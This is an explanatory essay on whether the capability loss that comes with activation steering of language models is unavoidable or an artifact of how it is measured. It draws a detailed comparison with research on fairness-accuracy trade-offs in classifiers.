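# Are steering trade-offs between control and capability real or artifacts of evaluation?

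## What steering is and what a trade-off curve shows

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters learned in training. Researchers have used steering to make models flatter their users less, to raise or lower how often models refuse requests, and to reduce social bias in their answers. Steering usually also makes the model worse at things nobody meant to change, such as answering factual questions or writing fluent text, and this loss tends to grow as the steering gets stronger. It is still unclear whether the loss is unavoidable, an effect of how people measure it, or a defect of particular methods.

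### Adding a vector to the activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B. Each of that model's 32 layers reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and the running list is the residual stream. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, compare the residual stream to a program's intermediate memory, where changing a value changes the later computation.

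Steering makes such a change on purpose. In its most common form it takes the activations h at a chosen layer and adds a fixed vector:

h′ = h + αv

The steering vector v is a direction with as many entries as h, and the strength α sets how far to move along it. Later layers then work from h′ instead of h. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Steering relies on the assumption that models store many concepts as directions, so that moving along one makes the concept more intense. This works for many behaviours, but it isn't a general law. For instance, models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle.

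Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a widely used recipe for v. (Later papers usually cite the work as Rimsky et al. 2024.) They start from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people modify the model, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers make two copies of each question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They run both through the model, record the activations at that final letter, subtract, and average over all N pairs:

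v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The two copies differ only in the answer letter, so whatever they share cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over hundreds of questions then removes most of what is specific to any one question. At run time, the method adds αv at every token after the user's prompt.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector with α = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector, which should have raised the sycophancy score, lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60.

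A strength of 1 means different things in different layers and models, because the typical length of h varies between them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector αv divided by the average length of h. A value of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth as long as the average activation.

Steering through sparse autoencoders takes its directions from a separate network, which researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. People (or another model) label a feature only after training, by looking at the texts on which it is active. They might label one "gender bias awareness", then turn it up or down. The edit can still be an addition along a direction, but the label describes where the feature is active, which may be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes it. Some versions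 also translate the activations into the dictionary and back, and Wehner and colleagues note that this reduces capability further because the rebuilt activations never quite match the originals.

### The two axes

Efficacy is how far steering produces the behaviour it aims at. Capability is performance on tasks that it was not meant to change; some papers call it utility. The usual measures of efficacy are:

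- Multiple-choice shift: the change in the probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour.
- Judge score: another language model's rating of how strongly free-form text shows the behaviour, for example from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 4.

And of capability:

- MMLU: accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects.
- GSM8K: accuracy on grade-school maths word problems that take several steps.
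- Fluency: a judge's rating of how natural and error-free the text is.
- Perplexity: how badly the model predicts the next token of ordinary text, so lower is better.

Two measures of the same axis can disagree. Raj steered four models with hallucination vectors that had worked on multiple-choice questions, then had a judge score free-form answers from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 1.86. Adding the vector and subtracting it both raised the average to about 2.08, so vectors that could move scores in either direction on the multiple-choice test only raised them on the free-form one. Capability measures also have faults, some large enough to change the conclusion about whether steering reduces capability.

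### Dominance and the frontier

One choice of method, layer and strength gives one operating point, a pair of values for efficacy and capability. Running the same method at several strengths gives several points, and joining them gives a trade-off curve. Here is an invented example, with both columns on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Setting (invented) | Efficacy | Accuracy on an unrelated test |
|---|---|---|
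| Method A, weak | 20 | 70 |
| Method A, medium | 50 | 66 |
| Method A, strong | 80 | 50 |
| Method B | 50 | 69 |

An operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of points that no available point dominates.

Suppose only method A exists. All three of its settings are on the frontier, because each increase in efficacy loses some accuracy. Going from weak to medium adds 30 points of efficacy and loses 4 points of accuracy. Going from medium to strong adds another 30 points of efficacy and loses 16 points of accuracy. Someone who turns up the strength moves along the frontier to a different compromise, but does not improve steering itself.

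A second method, B, matches A's medium setting on efficacy and beats it by 3 points on accuracy, so it dominates that setting and replaces it on the frontier. B moves the frontier because it reaches a pair, (50, 69), that was previously out of reach. It does so only in the middle, since A's weak setting is still a point more accurate than B and A's strong setting still has far more effect.

Comparing B with A's strong setting in the table is misleading. B scores 69 on capability against A's 50, but most of that gap exists because B steers less. A fair comparison holds efficacy fixed, and the gap is then 3 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 3-point gap could well be due to chance unless both methods answered the same questions and the analysis pairs their answers.

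Real trade-off curves can cross. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plots steering effect on personality traits against text quality, measured as the lower of two ratings, fluency and adherence to the prompt. Its own method beats the alternatives over almost the whole range, but Linear-AcT does better in a narrow band of extremely high fluency and moderate effect. The better method therefore depends on which combination of effect and quality the user needs.

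Trade-off curves can also bend back on themselves. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Past the peak there is no trade-off, because a lower strength gives more of the behaviour and more coherent, relevant text. Including those points in an average makes steering look worse than it would be for a user who chose a sensible strength.

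### How the question arose

As early as 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention* steered the model LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers and reported that stronger steering made its answers more truthful but less helpful. That makes sense, since a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment" to every question.

Six months later, Panickssery and colleagues reported less damage. Their unsteered Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.63 on a two-option version of MMLU, and the steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65, which they interpreted as no significant effect. Guessing scores 0.5 on that version, so the lowest-scoring steered model had lost nearly half of the original's margin over chance. They had also excluded larger steering strengths because those visibly degraded the text. Their finding is useful to practitioners, but it provides little evidence of how much damage stronger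 steering would do.

Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet raised the question of how strong steering can be before the damage begins. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the model. Turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge. Such demonstrations didn't measure what else the steering changed. In October, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured those other effects.

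Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and political views. The team steered the model with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and tested it on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy held up reasonably well for all 29 features between −5 and 5. The team called this range a "sweet spot" and was surprised that so many different features shared it. Outside it, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases so far that the model became unusable.

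Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, show how strong steering can impair a model's output. They asked the model to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and" while turning up the feature for gender bias awareness. At strength 0, the model gave several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At 5, it gave one completion, followed by a comment that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it didn't complete the sentence and instead produced rambling text about men going into elementary teaching.

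Steering changed the model's behaviour inside the sweet spot. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Another feature, "multiple perspectives and balance", lowered a standard social bias score by about 3% at strength 5 without reducing accuracy on the same test. But steering also affected behaviours it wasn't aimed at. Over the same range, the gender bias awareness feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. MMLU accuracy can stay flat even when steering one behaviour also changes another.

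The case study is good evidence that feature steering on Claude 3 Sonnet has a usable range, but incomplete evidence about the trade-off. It plots capability against steering strength and measures changes in behaviour only between −5 and 5, so it doesn't show whether the capability lost at 12 came with any extra efficacy. The accuracy figures also rest on ten sampled answers per question, which the team calls noisy, so the study could have missed a small loss within the usable range.

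*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) calls the trade-off a "persistent challenge" of the field. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison so far, tracing efficacy against side effects for 19 activation steering methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Side effects, averaged over eleven measures, generally grew with efficacy. None of the 19 methods achieved higher efficacy than a well-written prompt without also causing greater side effects. At very low strengths, though, some interventions improved performance on tasks they weren't aimed at.

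### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that the trade-off is real can mean quite different things by it.

The strongest interpretation of a trade-off curve is that every possible intervention that achieves a given efficacy must reduce capability. Measured curves cannot establish this, because an untested method might do better. The claim needs an argument about how models compute, for example that a large enough push takes activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. A single intervention that gained efficacy without losing capability would refute the claim.

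A much more modest reading is that this method reduces capability on this model. Measurement is enough to establish that claim, which holds if accuracy on held-out data falls as steering strength rises. In the invented example, suppose that the unsteered model scores 70. At an efficacy of 50, method A then loses 4 points and method B loses 1, so 3 of the 4 points lost with A are due to A itself. The table doesn't show whether the remaining point is due to something specific to B or would be lost with any method.

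A loss in capability may also appear only under one way of measuring. To test for this, researchers can keep the steered model fixed and change the benchmark, the scoring rule or the baseline. If the loss disappears under every reasonable alternative, it was mostly an artifact of the original test. The same check can reveal a loss that the first measure missed.

The local claim is easy to confuse with the universal one because evidence for it accumulates quickly. Yang and colleagues found such evidence across 19 methods, but all of it comes from two fairly small models of the same family. Their comparison also gives a reason to be cautious about the universal claim. Methods that learn their intervention through training were generally more effective for the same damage than methods that read a direction straight off the activations, so at least some of the damage from the simpler methods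 was avoidable.

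## The fairness argument that accuracy must be given up

An argument that a trade-off is unavoidable has to cover methods nobody has tried yet. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have such an argument about a different trade-off. They ask whether a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, must make more mistakes if it treats social groups alike. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy wrote in 2009 that all methods gave up some accuracy to make predictions depend less on group membership. Islam, Pan and Foulds, in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, call this trade-off "conventional wisdom" and one of the main reasons few organisations use fairness techniques.

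### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. If everyone got a loan, 60 people in group A and 30 in group B would repay. The shares who would repay, 0.6 and 0.3, are the groups' base rates. A classifier predicts who will repay, and the lender approves those people. The classifier's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct, and its error rate is the share that are wrong.

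Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for this situation. These three come up most often in the argument about accuracy:

- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: among people who would repay, the approval rate is the same in both groups, and among people who would default it is also the same in both groups.
- Equal opportunity: the approval rate is the same in both groups among people who would repay, with no requirement about the others.

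Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity partly because demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the example, a perfect classifier approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, which violates demographic parity. But it satisfies equalised odds, because in both groups it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default. Hardt and colleagues also objected that demographic parity doesn't ensure fairness, since a lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still comply as long as the approval rates matched.

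Equalised odds can still reduce accuracy when the classifier is imperfect. Lenders often approve everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off. At each cut-off, the lender approves some share of the people who would repay and some share of those who would default, and equalised odds requires both shares to match across groups. If the score separates good borrowers from bad ones well in group A but poorly in group B, the lender has to use a pair of shares that is achievable in group B, and so makes worse decisions about group A than the score allows.

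### Why a constraint cannot help

The basic argument needs no statistics. Let F be the set of all classifiers the lender could use, and let C be the subset that satisfies the chosen fairness criterion.

1. Every classifier in C is also in F.
2. The most accurate classifier in F is therefore at least as accurate as the most accurate one in C.
3. If the most accurate classifier in F happens to satisfy the criterion, it is also in C, and fairness costs nothing.
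4. If it breaks the criterion, and no classifier in C ties with it, then every fair classifier is less accurate.

These steps work for any constraint. They would apply to steering if the unsteered model were the best available at the tasks that measure capability and every model with the desired behaviour were worse at those tasks.

The argument makes several assumptions. It judges all the classifiers on one fixed population, using the same information about each applicant, so it doesn't cover a lender who collects better data. It also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are biased, the argument still holds for accuracy measured against them, but that may not be the accuracy anyone cares about. Finally, it compares the best classifier with the best fair classifier. A lender's existing model may be less accurate than the best classifier, so a fair classifier could be more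 accurate than the model it replaces.

### How the cost depends on the link between group and outcome

The argument shows when some accuracy must be lost, but not how much. *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018) relates the amount lost to how well the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership. Their 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*, gives the details.

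For an applicant with features x, let η(x) be the probability of repaying and g(x) the probability of belonging to group A. A lender with no fairness requirement approves the applicant when η(x) is greater than c. The threshold c depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and equals 0.5 if a bad loan and a wrongly refused one are equally bad. Menon and Williamson prove that the best lender under a fairness requirement approves when

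η(x) > c + λ(g(x) − c′)

Here λ is the weight given to fairness, and c′ is a second threshold from the fairness measure. When λ is positive, the cut-off rises for applicants whose features suggest group A and falls for those whose features suggest group B. If the lender knows each applicant's group, the rule reduces to two cut-offs, one for each group.

Only applicants whose decisions change add to the loss, each in proportion to the distance between η(x) and c. When c = 0.5, refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%, while refusing someone with a 95% chance raises it from 5% to 95%. A lender who needs to change some decisions can therefore limit the loss by starting with the borderline cases.

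This explains the shape of the frontier. When fairness is measured by the difference between the groups' approval rates, no accuracy is lost up to the level of fairness that the unconstrained best classifier already has. Beyond that level accuracy falls, and each further step towards equal rates reduces it by at least as much as the one before. If the features that predict repayment reveal little about group membership, the rates can be brought close together before accuracy falls. The loss begins sooner when the same features predict both, because even a modest requirement then changes many decisions, some of them about applicants whose outcome was nearly certain. Menon and Williamson stress that this loss comes from the problem and not from any particular technique.

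### A floor under the error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a simpler result, which needs only the base rates. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error in A + error in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

If a lender approves 50 people in a group where 60 would repay, at least 10 of its decisions must be wrong. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate. Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same approval rate, r. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least |0.6 − r| + |r − 0.3|, which is never less than 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

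Even a lender who knew exactly who would repay could do no better:

| Approved in each group | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 45 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The result sets no such minimum for the error rate across all applicants, because that rate depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B makes up only a tenth of the applicants and the all-knowing lender approves 60% of each group, it makes no mistakes about group A and is wrong about 30% of group B. Its overall error rate is then just 3%, although all the errors are in the smaller group.

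A lender can also lower the floor by accepting approximate parity. Zhao and Gordon show that any gap between the approval rates is subtracted from the floor. If the lender lets the rates differ by 0.1, the floor falls from 0.3 to 0.2. At a gap of 0.3 it reaches zero, because the perfect classifier is then allowed.

This floor equals the error added by the fairness requirement when the unconstrained classifier is perfect, but otherwise the two can differ. Suppose that the base rates are 0.9 and 0.8, and that the lender knows nothing useful about individual applicants. The most accurate policy is to approve everyone. It is wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and these error rates sum to 0.3, well above the floor of 0.1. The policy already satisfies demographic parity, so the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the groups' base rates differ.

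Two better-known impossibility results, by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, concern conflicts between fairness criteria rather than between fairness and accuracy. When base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect classifier can't in general satisfy equalised odds and also give scores that mean the same thing in both groups.

### The trade-off as a fact about the world

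Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, make the strongest claim that the trade-off is real, calling it an "independent, external constraint" on fair machine learning. They argue that a good model trained on a representative sample will reproduce whatever differences between groups exist in the population, so removing those differences from its decisions makes the decisions less accurate.

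Poe and El Mestari direct this argument against researchers who think the conflict between fairness and accuracy is a matter of framing. Cooper and Abrams, for instance, argued in 2021 that it results from treating the two as competing goals in an optimisation problem. Poe and El Mestari reply that writing down an optimisation problem can't have caused the groups to differ. In their view, if the designers chose to predict something else, such as another measure of economic success, they would only produce a different disparity.

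Poe and El Mestari conclude that people most want fairness methods where groups differ most, which is also where equal outcomes require the model to ignore most of what it has learned. At some point, a simple quota would produce the same result. They want researchers to be more open about how much accuracy a model loses to achieve equal outcomes, but they don't argue against that goal.

Poe and El Mestari's reply to the framing argument works well for demographic parity, because Zhao and Gordon's floor depends on the base rates and doesn't change with how the designers think about the problem. But they also treat all the usual fairness criteria as versions of one idea, similar outcomes for groups, and hold that accuracy always conflicts with it where groups differ. Equalised odds is a counterexample, because the perfect lender satisfies it despite a 30-point difference in base rates. The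 designers' choice of criterion therefore affects whether accuracy must be given up, even though it can't change who repays.

Poe and El Mestari's experiments don't add much to the case. They generated three artificial datasets, applied existing fairness methods to them, and measured how much closer the groups became. One method reduced their measure of group difference on the first dataset from 2,356 to 2.3. This shows that such methods can distort data heavily, but the paper doesn't report the accuracy of any classifier, so we can't tell how much the distortion would reduce accuracy.

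### From the theorems to a trained model

None of these results shows how much accuracy would be lost in a real application, or that the models people actually use are the best ones possible. Zhao and Gordon's experiment illustrates both gaps. They trained neural networks on data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so under exact demographic parity the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197. The network without any fairness training already had a sum of 0.275.

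To make the predictions more equal, they added a second network to predict each person's gender from the first network's internal features, and trained the first network to make gender harder to predict. They varied the weight on this extra goal and tested the results on data on 15,060 people. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the first network predicted to be high earners.

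| Weight on fairness | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, most of the parity gap was gone, and overall error had risen by only 0.9 percentage points. The theorem does little to explain the size of that rise, because for a gap of 0.032 it only requires the group errors to sum to at least 0.165, and the actual sum was 0.295.

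Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. Most of that extra error was avoidable. Suppose someone used the weight-5 network for seven in eight people, chosen at random, and predicted a low income for everyone else. Always predicting a low income is wrong for about 25% of people, so this mixture would have an overall error of about 17.6%. Its parity gap would be 0.028, the same as the weight-50 network's. At least 2.5 of the 4.4 points that the weight-50 network lost were therefore due to how Zhao and Gordon trained it, not to demographic parity. It is harder to tell whether the 0.9 points lost at a weight of 5 were also avoidable, because nobody knows how accurate the best possible classifier for these data would be, with or without the constraint.

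## The fairness argument that the cost comes from data, baselines and methods

Critics of the fairness trade-off mostly accept the proof that a constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy, but they argue that real projects don't meet the proof's conditions. The recorded outcomes may be wrong, the models may be far from the best possible, and researchers could often collect better information.

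Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, describe how researchers came to assume the trade-off. In their account, researchers ran or cited experiments in which accuracy fell as fairness rose, so they treated the two as competing goals. Most never analysed the conflict theoretically, and the field came to accept it however a project measured fairness and accuracy. Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness", because people could just as well talk about the "cost of accuracy" and the usual wording implies that only fairness needs a justification. Their account is a reading of the literature and not a count of papers, so it suggests why people might have stopped checking but can't show that any particular trade-off is false.

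### Accuracy scored against biased records

Lenders in the United States have systematically refused loans to qualified Black applicants. If the records label those applicants as likely defaulters, a classifier that correctly approves them is marked wrong. Cooper and Abrams conclude that a trade-off measured on such records is between fairness and past unfairness, which makes the conflict "tautological".

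Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), tested the idea by simulation, since nobody has unbiased labels for real lending or hiring data. They gave each person a true label and a recorded one, and varied how often bias corrupted the recorded label. They trained classifiers on the recorded labels and tested them against both sets of labels. They used wholly artificial data as well as COMPAS, a set of records about reoffending in a Florida county. For COMPAS, they treated the existing labels as true, added bias to make the recorded labels, and dropped some people from the test data so that the true outcome was equally common in both groups.

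Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the recorded labels but more accurate when scored against the true labels. Their advantage on the true labels grew as the recorded labels became more biased.

Wick and colleagues also ran the COMPAS test without equalising the groups. Fairness then reduced accuracy even against the true labels, and it began to improve accuracy only once the recorded labels were heavily biased. So the effect of fairness on accuracy depended on whether the bias in the records outweighed the real difference between the groups.

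Their second experiment made the training data unrepresentative by including too few members of the protected group who had good outcomes. An ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Two fairness methods that relied on statistics from the skewed training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which equalised approval rates on a separate, representative sample without labels, was both fairer and more accurate than the ordinary classifier. It was more accurate even when measured against the recorded labels, so the gain doesn't depend on access to hidden true labels, although it does depend on having the representative sample.

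Wick and colleagues concede that, stated generally, their argument seems to "beg the question", because it assumes the truth is fair and then finds that fairness helps. They reply that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy. That is correct, but their simulations show only what biased labels would do, not how biased any real labels are.

In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer worried that *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) attacked a straw man, because several fairness papers already said that their methods lost accuracy only as measured on biased data. After the authors replied, the reviewer conceded that the field might be more confused about this than the reviewer had thought. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the experiments.

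Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, put the bias somewhere else. They assume that the labels are correct but that a test measures one group less well than the other. In their example, half of each group is qualified, and scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, qualified people average 4 and unqualified people average 0, so the most accurate cut-off is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 4 and 1. The best cut-off there is 2.5, halfway between them. (The paper prints 1.5, apparently a slip.)

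If the advantaged group keeps its cut-off of 2, equal opportunity requires the same cut-off for the disadvantaged group, because qualified people score alike in both. The bell curves imply these error rates for the disadvantaged group:

| Cut-off | Data | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Given | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | Given | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
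| 2 | Ideal | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

On the given data, fairness adds 2.4 percentage points of error. In the ideal data, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group average 0, as in the advantaged group, instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 is then both the most accurate choice and the fair one. Only the data used to score the classifier have changed. Dutta and colleagues prove that, in their setting, such ideal data always exist when the features separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group.

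But a proof that ideal data exist doesn't show that they describe anything real. In the example, using the ideal data means assuming that, without bias, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would have scored a point lower on average, and we can't confirm that from the scores. Someone else could propose ideal data in which those people average 2. The best cut-off would then be 3, which would exclude 16% of the group's qualified members. Dutta and colleagues rule this out by requiring the ideal data to separate qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups, but that requirement is also an assumption about an unbiased world. They note that more than one ideal dataset can meet it and suggest choosing the one closest to the given data.

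Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, are more open about the choice. They score accuracy in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where traits such as race or gender have no causal effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal there by construction, and they say this can be justified if discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference between groups. Since nobody can observe that world, they approximate it by adjusting the real data. They could compare the adjusted data with the fair world in simulations, where they had built both, but not for real mortgage records.

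The main weakness of the objection is that researchers who may choose the ideal can choose one that makes the trade-off disappear. The objection is much stronger when separate evidence shows that the records are wrong, and roughly how wrong.

### Small costs in four public programmes

A trade-off can be real but too small to matter. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, looked for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four programmes that can help only a limited number of people. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask for donations.

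| Programme | What the model predicts | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Who will be booked into jail within a year | White and non-white residents | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Which properties have serious violations | Higher- and lower-income areas | 0.47 |
| Student support, El Salvador | Who will drop out of school | Students well above the usual age for their grade, and others | 0.71 |
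| School crowdfunding, United States | Which requests will go unfunded | Schools with more and less poverty | 0.83 |

Accuracy here means precision, the share of selected people, properties or requests that turn out to be real cases. Fairness means equal opportunity, which requires the programme to reach the same share of real cases (its recall) in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues ranked everyone by predicted risk, then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected fixed. They set the cut-offs on data from one period and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to.

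Every model was substantially unequal before the adjustment. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white residents, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps, and average precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. Johnson County had room for 500 people, so one point is five people. High p-values can't prove that there was no loss of precision, particularly with so few time periods to compare, but a loss of this size would be hard to notice in practice.

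The result fits Menon and Williamson's theory, in which changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that having few places helps, because when a programme can take only the highest-risk people, real cases are common both just above and just below the cut-off. Replacing someone from one group with someone from another then often swaps one correct choice for another. They expect accuracy to fall more where programmes have more places, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. They didn't establish that the shortage of places explains the result, and precision in Johnson County stayed about the same for every list size they tried.

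These four cases refute the belief that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy. But they concern only equal recall, and a stricter requirement such as demographic parity could reduce accuracy more on the same data.

### Methods that start from different models

Researchers can also misjudge a trade-off by comparing methods unfairly. Suppose an old method makes error rates exactly equal across groups with 78% accuracy, while a new method reaches 80% but leaves a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups' error rates. The new method looks better, but the old one might also reach 80% if it were allowed the same gap. The new method may also have started from a more accurate model, in which case the gain has nothing to do with how it handles fairness.

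Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that both mistakes had distorted comparisons with postprocessing. This simple method, from Hardt's 2016 paper with Price and Srebro, takes a finished model's risk scores and sets a separate cut-off for each group. Many later papers claimed to improve on it. To compare the methods properly, Cruz and Hardt worked as follows:

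1. Take each trained model, fair or not, and reset its cut-offs to maximise accuracy with no regard for fairness. They call this "unprocessing", and it shows how good the underlying risk scores are.
2. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after this step, using validation data.
3. Reset that one model's cut-offs again, this time for each permitted gap in error rates, to trace a whole curve.
4. Compare the curve with all the original models on test data.

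The study paired four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, for a total of 20 combinations including the standard models. It trained each combination 50 times with different settings, producing 1,000 models in each of 11 tests. The tests used six datasets covering subjects such as income, employment and health care. In every test, the trade-off curve from the most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

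In three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model. Cruz and Hardt infer that the fairness method found better risk scores, and that simple cut-offs on those scores could then achieve fairness. Computing time may explain the better scores, since one of the best-performing fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. An ordinary model with the same resources might have caught up.

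The trade-off remains in Cruz and Hardt's result, because the best model's curve still slopes and equalizing error rates still lowers accuracy. Most of the apparent progress in moving the frontier disappears, however. If anything, the finding strengthens the case that these datasets have a real frontier, because hundreds of attempts with more elaborate methods failed to get past it. The evidence covers only data in tables, where standard models are probably close to the best possible, and not images or text. Theorists have also constructed cases where postprocessing is far from optimal.

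A curve traced from the best available model could still lie below the best possible one. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the best possible curve directly from each person's probability of a good outcome. If someone has a 70% chance of repaying, even the best decision about them has a 30% chance of being wrong, and averaging these figures across people gives the lowest error rate any classifier could have. Making decisions fairer means changing the cut-off for each group, and recalculating the error with the new cut-offs gives the lowest possible error at each level of fairness. The method uses only the probabilities and the group labels, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on the probabilities. If they come from biased records, the curve shows the best trade-off as measured against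 those records.

### Better data for property taxes

The basic theorem assumes that the classifier's information about each person is fixed. In Dutta and colleagues' example, suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which qualified people average 2 and unqualified people average 1. With this added information, the fair rule's error rate falls from 9.1% to about 7.3%, and the most accurate rule's falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. Fairness still reduces accuracy, but by 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.4.

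The largest real test of this idea concerns property taxes. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. Local assessors estimate each home's value, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. Smith and colleagues measured accuracy by the average percentage gap between the estimate and the sale price, and they defined an assessment as unfair if it overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. For example, if an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the owner of the cheaper home pays tax on 120% of its price and the other owner on only 90%. By one standard measure, 98% of counties had this problem.

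Accuracy and fairness can improve together here because both suffer when an assessor has little information about individual homes. The assessor then tends to guess values near the local average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. More information spreads the estimates out and reduces both errors.

In their first experiment, Smith and colleagues compared a model that used three characteristics of each property with one that used up to 12 more. Of 2,059 counties, 908 showed statistically significant changes in both accuracy and fairness, and both improved in 907 of those. The model with three characteristics was very weak, though, so it had plenty of room to improve.

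The second experiment used a more realistic baseline, a model that already had the official assessment and the date of sale. Adding public census data about the neighbourhood significantly changed both measures in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of them, and the other nine had a trade-off. The headline figure of 96% covers only those 238 counties. Across all 1,619, the census data significantly improved both measures in about one in seven.

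Even in property tax, more accurate assessments aren't always fairer. Owners can appeal their assessments, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes did so at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals mostly lower the assessments of overvalued expensive homes, which makes assessments more accurate on average but less fair.

The trade-off also depends on the fairness measure. Smith and colleagues define fairness by errors relative to sale price, so a perfectly accurate assessor is automatically fair, which isn't true under demographic parity. They acknowledge that trade-offs may be more common where assessors are already close to the best achievable accuracy. Sale prices can also be biased, since buyers and appraisers may undervalue homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

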